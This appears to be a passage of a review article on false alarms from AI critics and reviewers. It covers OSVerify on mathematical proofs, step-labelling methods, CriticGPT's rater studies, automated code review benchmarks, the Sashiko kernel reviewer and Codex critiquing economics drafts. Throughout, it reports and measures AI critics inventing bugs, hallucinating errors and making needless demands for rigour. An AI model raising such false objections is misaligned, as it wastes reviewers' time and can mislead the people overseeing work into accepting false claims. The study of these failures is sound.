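| gpt-5-mini, OSVerify | 82.9 ± 1.6% | 85.7 ± 0.3% | 60.0 ± 9.1% |

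OSVerify has a higher hit rate than voting under the same cap, so it discriminates better. Extra computation does not explain the gain, since with about 128,000 tokens per solution on Putnam100, voting reached 41.4%, OSVerify 86.2% and the version with a trained validator 94.8%.

Nie and colleagues chose each threshold on the test solutions, which a real user could not do without knowing which solutions are valid. They also ran a more realistic test on Putnam100, setting the threshold with 100 other valid Putnam solutions. With a target false alarm rate of 5%, OSVerify rejected 45 of the 58 invalid solutions and 2 of the 50 valid ones, while voting could not reject any. Two rejections out of 50 are compatible with an underlying false alarm rate of about 0.5% to 14%.

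The spreads in the table come from redrawing the recorded votes with the solutions held fixed, so they leave out the uncertainty from having so few solutions. Hard2Verify has 37 valid solutions after relabeling and FirstProof-Eval has 35, so a 5% cap allows one wrong rejection on each. With a 0% cap, the spreads can be very large. For example, OSVerify with gpt-5-mini has a hit rate of 72.1 ± 21.9% on Putnam100 and 33.9 ± 25.5% on FirstProof-Eval.

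The researchers deliberately used weak models to imitate problems that are too hard for the critic to solve, so it is unknown how much a frontier model would gain on problems it can solve. On Hard2Verify, where voting with gpt-5-mini already caught 82.9% of the invalid solutions, OSVerify added less than three points.

The validator can also check other critics' alarms. On Hard2Verify, the researchers applied it to a method that verifies a proof in self-contained blocks. With a 0% cap, voting on that method's verdicts could not reject any invalid solutions, but adding the validator raised the hit rate to 92.6%.

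### Training the validator

The validator was trained on 1,687 examples, each a single proposed error. The right ruling on an error proposed in a valid solution is "not real" or "minor". For an invalid solution, the researchers kept a proposed error as "substantial" only if a validator with access to reference material had confirmed it in at least three of five rulings. The hit rate on Putnam100 was 89.6% with this filter and 84.8% without it. Like meta-verification, the filter addresses the problem that an objection to a flawed solution can still be false.

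When Mahdavi and colleagues rewarded a judge for its verdicts on whole proofs, the judge mostly became stricter. The trained validator instead caught more invalid solutions under the same cap, at least on Putnam100 and FirstProof-Eval.

The large gain on Putnam100 may have another explanation. The 50 valid solutions there are official ones from the competition's archive, while language models wrote the 58 invalid ones. A validator could therefore do well by learning to be lenient toward solutions written in the official style, without judging errors any better. Of the 903 training errors from valid solutions, 774 came from the researchers' Putnam collection, presumably from official solutions too. Training did not help on Hard2Verify, where models wrote every solution. Nie and colleagues explain this differently, saying that the proposer had already reached its limit there, so a better validator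 had almost nothing left to confirm. Testing the validator on valid Putnam proofs written by models would help to decide between the two explanations.

### Errors in research papers

Nie and colleagues also ran OSVerify with stronger, closed models on current mathematics, including 11 OpenAI preprints with claimed solutions to central problems in their fields. It reported mistakes in all 11, and experts confirmed them, although the main conclusions held after revision. It also found a mistake in an early version of a proof of the Manin constant conjecture, a question in number theory that had been open for more than 50 years. Human readers and 12 rounds of review by other AI systems had missed the mistake.

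OSVerify can evidently find errors that careful readers overlook. But the paper reports only the alarms that experts confirmed, not how many they refuted, so the precision of the alarms is unknown, as is the time experts spent on false ones.

In another case, OSVerify acted as the critic for a problem-solving agent that proved three open statements in relative Langlands duality, a set of conjectures relating integrals of highly symmetric functions to special values of L-functions. OSVerify passed the final proofs, which experts then confirmed, but the account doesn't include how many sound attempts it rejected earlier. Shurui Liu co-wrote both the OSVerify paper and the Manin paper, so the case studies are not independent tests.

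### Majority votes on single steps

*ScalePRM* replaces expensive expert labels for single steps with repeated checks by a model. Qwen3-32B checks each solution 16 times without seeing the correct answer, and a majority vote decides the label of each step. A smaller model then learns from one critique per solution, chosen at random from those whose verdicts match the vote on every step.

The vote removes false alarms that occur by chance. If the checker flags a correct step in 30% of its runs, a majority of 16 independent runs flags it about 3% of the time. But if the checker flags the step in 70% of its runs, the majority flags it about 93% of the time, and the false alarm becomes a training label.

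The researchers labeled 788 steps without seeing the model's labels. The vote matched their labels on 89% of the steps, and a single check matched on 76%, but the researchers don't split the disagreements into false alarms and misses. The benchmark results don't separate the two either. On *PROCESSBENCH*, a critic trained on the voted labels has an F1 of 67.5, against 63.9 for one trained on single checks.

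In a second method, the checker criticizes its own critique and then merges the two texts. The prompt lists correct steps marked as incorrect among the mistakes to look for. This gave a smaller gain, with an F1 of 65.8.

A third method let the checker see the correct final answer. The critic trained on its labels reached 66.4, lower than with the vote. *ScalePRM* attributes this to the checker relying too much on the answer, marking flawed steps correct when the solution's final answer is right and sound steps incorrect when it is wrong. The second mistake adds false alarms in flawed solutions to the training data, and the model's verdicts on error-free solutions would not reveal them.

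The vote compares verdicts but not reasons. Two runs that reject the same step count as agreement even if one found a real error and the other invented one, and a critic that learns to write rationales may learn from either rationale. Shao and colleagues found this flaw in their first reward, and checking the reasons before choosing a critique might remove it.

### Objections that a program can settle

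A program can settle some arithmetic objections without a second opinion. The prompt in *ScalePRM* includes an example critique that disputes a solution's value of 1.419067 for 1.0175 to the power of 20 and gives 1.41478 instead. The critique is correct, but one that invented an arithmetic mistake would read the same way, and a single line of code can distinguish the two.

The verifier that Zhao and colleagues trained runs such code before each verdict. When the code's output contradicted the written analysis in a training example, the model writing the example reconsidered until the two agreed.

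On *PROCESSBENCH*, the verifier's average F1 was 79.3 with written reasoning alone, 79.9 when it also wrote code without running it, and 80.5 when it ran the code. The gain is small because the written reasoning already catches most of the errors that the code would. For a version trained on code alone, running the code raised F1 from 64.2 to 69.6. The researchers did not report how the code affected false alarms. They attribute the verifier's advantage over earlier process reward models mainly to finding more errors. Code should help most with invented arithmetic mistakes, but these results don't show that it does.

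They also combined two checks to label the training data. In the first, a model tries many times to finish the solution from each step, and a step counts as good if the success rate after it is at least 0.8 times the rate before it. Used alone, this check could teach a critic to raise false alarms. If a correct step leads to a harder route and the success rate falls from 50% to 35%, the ratio is 0.7 and the check labels the step bad. In the second check, another model judges each step by reasoning and running code. The researchers discarded the whole solution if the two labels disagreed on any step, which removed about 51% of the data. A false alarm by the second model could enter the data only if the first check also labeled that step bad.

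### When the checker makes the same mistake

A second check is of little use if it repeats the critic's error, and the systems described here often use one model as both critic and checker. The final DeepSeekMath-V2 model does both verification and meta-verification. In OSVerify's benchmark tests, the proposer and the validator start from the same base model, and Zhao and colleagues' verifier writes the program that checks its own objection.

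The automatic labeling procedure can become much less reliable when the verifier and meta-verifier share a misconception. Suppose the verifier invents an error in 10% of its analyses of a correct proof and always gives the same low score, with n = 16, m = 5 and k = 2. If each meta-verification wrongly confirms the error 20% of the time, independently of the others, the procedure mislabels the proof about 0.4% of the time. If the meta-verifier has the same misconception and always confirms the error, that rises to 49%. A verifier trained on this label would learn that the invented error was real.

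The OSVerify results suggest that this happens in practice. With gpt-oss-120b on Putnam100, the untrained system had a hit rate of 70.4% with a 5% cap but zero in every trial with a 0% cap. A hit rate of zero is possible only if a valid solution gets the highest possible score, with all 16 rulings confirming an error that doesn't invalidate it. Any threshold that accepts that solution then accepts every solution. In a test with 100 other Putnam solutions, OSVerify rejected two valid solutions even though it required all 16 rulings to agree. Additional rulings from the same validator would probably not change this. Training the validator, however, raised the hit rate with the 0% cap to 85.8%.

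Running code doesn't help if the program contains the critic's misreading. A program built on the misquoted step 2 of the notebook solution would print 11 and seem to confirm the objection. To avoid this, the program would have to start from the two equations in step 1. Running code also doesn't settle needless demands for rigor, because no program can determine whether subtracting 24 from both sides needs a cited rule.

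## Human readers and code reviewers faced with false alarms

When neither a program nor a second model can settle an objection, a person has to. A false alarm wastes that person's time, and it does more harm if the person believes it. Most of the evidence here comes from code review, where the critic comments on a program instead of a chain of reasoning. The false alarms are of the same kinds, invented bugs and needless demands.

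### CriticGPT and its raters

OpenAI pays contractors to rate ChatGPT's answers and trains the model on their ratings. Because contractors miss bugs, OpenAI trained a critic, CriticGPT, to help them. CriticGPT belonged to the GPT-4 family and is long out of date, but *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024) is one of the few studies in which people rated a critic's false alarms separately from its real findings.

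The researchers used two sets of faulty programs. For the first, contractors edited ChatGPT's code to insert a subtle bug and described it as if they had found it in a review. The contractors also had to check that an existing critic missed the bug in at least one of three attempts. The second set contained ChatGPT's own mistakes, which an earlier rater had noticed and described. The inserted bugs were more severe and harder to spot, while ChatGPT's own were more typical of model mistakes. Every program in both sets had a known bug, so the results give no false alarm rate for error-free code.

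Contractors saw four critiques of the same program without knowing who had written them. They rated each from 1 to 7 on several questions, including whether it named the known bug, whether it missed any severe problem, whether it contained at least one nitpick and whether it contained at least one "fake problem". The last two questions apply to the whole critique, so one invented bug counts the same as four.

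OpenAI's *Finding GPT‑4's mistakes with GPT‑4* (2024) reports that, on naturally occurring bugs, raters preferred CriticGPT's critiques to human ones in 62.8% of comparisons and to ChatGPT's in 62.7%. It attributes the preference over ChatGPT partly to fewer nitpicks and invented problems. On inserted bugs, raters preferred the model critiques to human ones more than 80% of the time, although the human reviewers had a median of five years' experience with Python and spent about fifty minutes on each program.

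Yet the human critiques contained far fewer nitpicks and invented bugs than those of either model. CriticGPT had a lower rate than ChatGPT, but McAleese and colleagues still call it "quite high". The raters were told to favor accurate critiques without nitpicks, so CriticGPT's extra real findings presumably outweighed its false ones, though the raters may also have missed some false claims. They agreed with one another less about nitpicks and invented problems than about whether a critique named the known bug, which they were shown.

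One published sample shows why a false claim can be hard to spot. CriticGPT reviewed two human-written functions that encrypt and decrypt text. It correctly objected that the code discards the tag that would reveal tampering. It also objected to importing the encryption library under the name Crypto and claimed that Cryptodome is the preferred name. McAleese and colleagues note that at least one comment on this program is a hallucinated bug but don't say which. It is most likely the import complaint, because the library, pycryptodome, does install under the name Crypto. A reader who doesn't know the library would have to look this up.

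### More real problems, more spurious ones

McAleese and colleagues found that critics that invented bugs more often also caught more real ones, since a long list of complaints is more likely to include any particular problem. They built a search method that lets the developer choose how long the list should be. CriticGPT attaches each comment to a quoted piece of code, and the search forces it to keep quoting:

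1. The model starts a critique with a quotation and writes four alternative versions.
2. A reward model, trained to predict the contractors' overall ratings, keeps the best two.
3. The model must add another quotation to each and again writes four versions. This happens three times, which brings the total to 28 critiques.
4. The search picks the critique with the highest value of reward score + λ × number of quotations.

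Suppose one critique has two comments and a reward score of 1.0, another has five comments and a score of 0.4, and each comment adds λ to the total. With λ = 0.1, the totals are 1.2 and 0.9, so the short critique ranks higher. With λ = 0.3, they are 1.6 and 1.9, so the long one does. The researchers tried four values of λ, which gave averages of two, three, four and five comments. Longer critiques covered more of the severe problems but also included more spurious ones.

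Changing λ therefore works much like changing a critic's criterion. Training did more than shift the criterion, since CriticGPT without the search was both more precise and better at finding the naturally occurring bugs than a version of ChatGPT trained on a similar budget. McAleese and colleagues do not know which λ would be best for training ChatGPT. They considered it too expensive to collect ratings and train a separate model at each setting.

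They also tested people working with the critic. Contractors received a form pre-filled with CriticGPT's comments, which they could keep, reword, delete or add to. They often kept or deleted comments and seldom added any. Raters preferred the resulting critiques to those of unassisted people in 60.4% of comparisons. The teams covered severe problems about as fully as the model did alone, with fewer nitpicks and invented bugs. On naturally occurring bugs, they combined high coverage with few false alarms better than the model did at any setting of λ.

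### Whether false criticisms misled the readers

The team critiques still contained more invented problems and nitpicks than those that people wrote alone. If the contractors had deleted every false comment, the rates should have been about equal, so some of CriticGPT's false alarms probably remained. The contractors may not have believed those comments, since a comment already on the form stays there unless someone removes it. OpenAI acknowledges in its announcement that trainers sometimes make labeling mistakes after seeing hallucinations, but it gives no rate. Its claim that people with CriticGPT's help "outperform" people without it 60% of the time refers to raters' preference for their critiques, not to how often their judgments were correct.

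In one experiment, CriticGPT reviewed answers from ChatGPT's training data, most of them not code, that a contractor had rated as flawless. When it reported a problem, a second contractor reviewed the answer with the critique in view. In 24% of these cases, the second contractor decided that the critique had found a problem serious enough to lower the answer's rating substantially. Without critiques, second contractors rated "flawless" answers that poorly 6% of the time.

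The researchers present this as evidence that the critic finds errors people overlook, which surely explains some of the difference. But the 24% covers only answers that the critic had flagged, while the 6% seems to cover flawless-rated answers in general. Convincing false criticisms would also raise the 24% figure, and the experiment had no independent check on which problems were real. In the other 76% of cases, the critique may have been false, or right about something minor.

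The second experiment did have an independent check. The researchers collected pairs of solutions to difficult programming problems, one that passed the problem's tests and one that failed. Contractors had twenty minutes to pick the correct solution without running any code. Seeing a critique of each solution did not significantly improve their choices. McAleese and colleagues suspect that the critic, an early version without the search, could not spot the bugs, because producing a correct solution had taken many attempts.

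This experiment could have measured how often false alarms mislead people. If the tests are thorough, any claim that the passing solution gives wrong output is a false alarm. Comparing the contractors' accuracy on pairs with and without such a claim would indicate its effect, though the comparison may be skewed if critics make more false claims about harder problems. The published result is an average over all pairs, so it may combine gains from correct critiques with harm from false ones. A cleaner test would show some readers a correct program with a false critique and others the same program without a critique, then count how often each group rejects it.

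### Noise in automated code review

Companies now use language models to review real code, and developers must read the models' comments on top of their other work. *CR-Bench* (Pereira, Sinha and colleagues, 2026) measured how much of this commentary is worth reading. It started from known bugs in large open-source projects, such as the web framework Django, and traced each one to the pull request (a set of proposed code changes) that introduced it. The model reviews the pull request without being told that it contains a bug.

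A second model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, sorts the reviewer's comments. A comment is a bug hit if it identifies the known bug, a valid suggestion if it makes some other sound and significant point, and noise if it is wrong, irrelevant or trivial. Two measures summarize the result:

usefulness rate = (bug hits + valid suggestions) / all comments

signal-to-noise ratio = (bug hits + valid suggestions) / noise

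The ratio adds no information beyond the usefulness rate U, because it equals U/(1 − U). A usefulness rate of 83.6%, for example, always gives a ratio of 5.1.

Pereira and colleagues compared a reviewer that reads the changes once with a "Reflexion" reviewer, which goes back over its first review and looks for bugs it missed. The table covers 174 manually checked pull requests. The numbers of bugs and comments are calculated from the published rates.

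| Reviewer | Known bugs found | Comments per pull request | Usefulness rate | Noise per pull request |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2, one pass | 47 | 7.6 | 83.6% | 1.2 |
| GPT-5.2, Reflexion | 57 | 6.4 | 66.1% | 2.2 |
| GPT-5-mini, one pass | 32 | 5.2 | 74.3% | 1.3 |
| GPT-5-mini, Reflexion | 48 | 8.6 | 47.7% | 4.5 |

With GPT-5.2, the second look found ten more known bugs but added about 160 noisy comments, or 16 for each extra bug. With GPT-5-mini, it added about 35 for each extra bug. The Reflexion prompt tells the model to look for missed bugs, and Pereira and colleagues suggest that the smaller model cannot conclude that none are left, so it makes noisy comments instead.

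These figures are not false alarm rates. Each pull request has a label for only one bug, and Pereira and colleagues acknowledge that it may have others. Precision, the share of comments that hit the labeled bug, is therefore only 3% to 5% for every reviewer, even when most of the comments are useful. The judge has no reference for deciding whether the other comments are right, and "noise" combines invented bugs with trivial remarks. Every pull request introduced a bug, so the benchmark can't show how a reviewer treats clean code. Pereira and colleagues describe the signal-to-noise ratio as a proxy for developers' trust, but no developers took part in the experiment.

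In *HalluJudge*, Tantithamthavorn, Lin and colleagues (2026) tested a review tool used by more than 4,000 engineers at the software company Atlassian. They had it comment on 97 pull requests with three different underlying models. Two researchers checked each of the 143 comments against the changed code, and a third settled disagreements. They judged 32 comments (22%) to be hallucinated, with a 95% interval of roughly 16% to 30%.

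In one of the paper's examples, a comment recommends calling isPresent on a value, as if the value were an Optional, a Java wrapper for values that may be missing. The next piece of code calls length on the same value, and an Optional has no length method, so the value must be ordinary text. The critic probably confused it with the result of the surrounding function, which does return an Optional. A reader can refute this comment from the changed lines alone. But the definition of a hallucination also includes any claim that the changed lines don't support and any remark outside the scope of the change. A comment that correctly points out a conflict with another file could therefore count as a hallucination, so some of the 22% may be true.

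The researchers then tested whether a model could filter out such comments before developers see them. The best of eight versions scored 0.85 on precision, recall and F1. Another version's published F1 (0.67) is lower than the harmonic mean of its precision and recall (0.69), so the figures are probably averages over hallucinated and sound comments. They therefore don't show how many of the 32 hallucinated comments the filter caught.

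Tantithamthavorn and colleagues tested the filter on 557 comments from live use that developers had marked with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. Depending on the version, 67% to 72% of the comments that the filter accepted had a thumbs-up, which they take as good alignment with developers' preferences. But 66% of all 557 comments had a thumbs-up, so accepting comments at random would have done nearly as well. The published figures imply that the version with the best F1 would have removed about 35% of the comments that developers liked and 37% of those they disliked.

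The reactions may partly explain this result. The researchers note that developers can give a comment a thumbs-up out of politeness or a thumbs-down because of personal taste. Most comments in the original sample of 2,000 received no reaction. Developers may also have liked convincing comments that were false. Without a check of the comments themselves, it is unclear whether the filter removes sound comments or developers approve of unsound ones.

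### A reviewer for Linux kernel patches

Linux kernel developers send patches to public mailing lists, where other developers review them. In March 2026, Roman Gushchin of Google announced Sashiko, a system that uses Gemini 3.1 Pro to review the patches sent to several of these lists. Gushchin (2026), in *Introduce Sashiko (agentic review of Linux kernel changes)*, reports that it found 53% of the bugs in a set of 1,000 recent problems. He identified these through the "Fixes:" tag, which developers add to a patch that repairs an earlier one. The set includes only bugs that human reviewers had missed, because a bug caught in review never enters the kernel and never needs the tag.

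Gushchin judges false alarms by reading Sashiko's reviews by hand. He says Sashiko is "rarely dead wrong" but sometimes nitpicks or reports too many issues of little value. He calls false positives much harder to measure than found bugs and asks for a vetted set of perfect commits, which would be the counterpart of the error-free solutions in mathematical benchmarks. Patches without a later fix can't simply serve as that set, because they may contain bugs that nobody has found yet.

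Developers debated the tool in April in the comments on LWN, a news site about Linux. Their comments are opinions and individual experiences, not measurements. One reader, iabervon, worried that developers would introduce new bugs while responding to convincing but false comments. Paf (2026), in *False positive identification rate*, replied that the worry was fair in the abstract but overblown. In Paf's experience, Sashiko had not yet been wrong when it firmly labeled something a bug, and it mostly phrased its weaker comments as doubts.

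A rough calculation shows how often developers would have to introduce bugs in response to false alarms for iabervon's worry to come true. Suppose 10 of every 100 patches have a bug, the reviewer finds 53% of the bugs, and developers fix every bug it finds. That removes 5.3 bugs. If the reviewer also raises false alarms on 30 of the 90 sound patches, developers would have to introduce a bug in response to about 18% of them to cancel the gain. Careful developers probably do better than that, but nobody has measured the false alarm rate or how developers respond to false alarms.

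Other commenters disagreed about how much time false alarms take. pbonzini (2026), in *Everyone insane or what?*, reported that most developers he had talked to found the rate of false positives acceptable, and that checking a comment took about as much effort as answering a human maintainer. He added that maintainers raise false positives too, but people call them questions. pm215 (2026), in *Everyone insane or what?*, replied that answering a human reviewer's mistaken question at least teaches the reviewer something, while a tool's false positives are "pure loss". Too many false positives may also lead people to ignore the tool's real findings.

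Answering a false alarm can also teach the developer something. calvinowens (2026), in *Neat*, often found it productive to work out why a comment was wrong, though he could see why someone in a hurry would not. He also admits that he let some of the tool's proposed solutions confuse him. This is a single case, but the CriticGPT study did not isolate this kind of effect.

### Objections to research drafts

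In research, readers often need specialist knowledge to recognize a false alarm. In *Theorist Toolbox*, Claude Opus 4.8 proposed results in economic theory about payments and rules that would discourage grade inflation, and OpenAI's Codex tried to refute them. The author then decided which objections were sound.

Codex found three real errors, and the author confirmed each one. The first claim held on average but not in every sample, and Codex supplied a small counterexample. The second was that the payments could balance without a subsidy, which turned out to be impossible. The third was that a construction was necessary, when the standard method already had the property in question. Someone reading quickly could easily have accepted all three claims.

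Codex also raised many false alarms, by the author's account. It treated standard conventions as errors, demanded unnecessary generality and read too much into degenerate cases, extreme situations where a formula breaks down for uninteresting reasons. He advises that a real finding usually comes with a concrete counterexample or identifies a step that doesn't follow, while a false one objects to a convention or asks for conditions the field takes for granted. This rule works better for needless demands for rigor than for invented errors, because a counterexample can violate one of the theorem's assumptions and a misquoted equation can make a sound step look wrong. He therefore also recommends checking the specific algebra before accepting or rejecting any finding.

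Like Nie and colleagues with OSVerify, he gives no count of the false alarms. He also had no second reader, and he was judging objections to results he had at first believed. If he dismissed a sound objection as a quarrel over conventions, the error would still be in the draft, whose mathematics he describes as unverified. The transcripts are public, so another economist could sort the objections again and compare.

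The same author also tried a setup that may reduce the harm from needless demands for rigor. A reviewing model could approve a result, reject it, or approve it with flags, which record unproven steps without blocking the result. The model rejected one result, a scheme meant to reward instructors for honest grading. In a small example, an instructor who always reported the average grade scored −1.130 and an honest one scored −1.348, so the scheme rewarded the wrong behavior. A reader can check that objection by recomputing the two scores. Assessing a flagged gap takes more judgment, but the gap can stay in the draft until someone who knows the field decides whether it matters.
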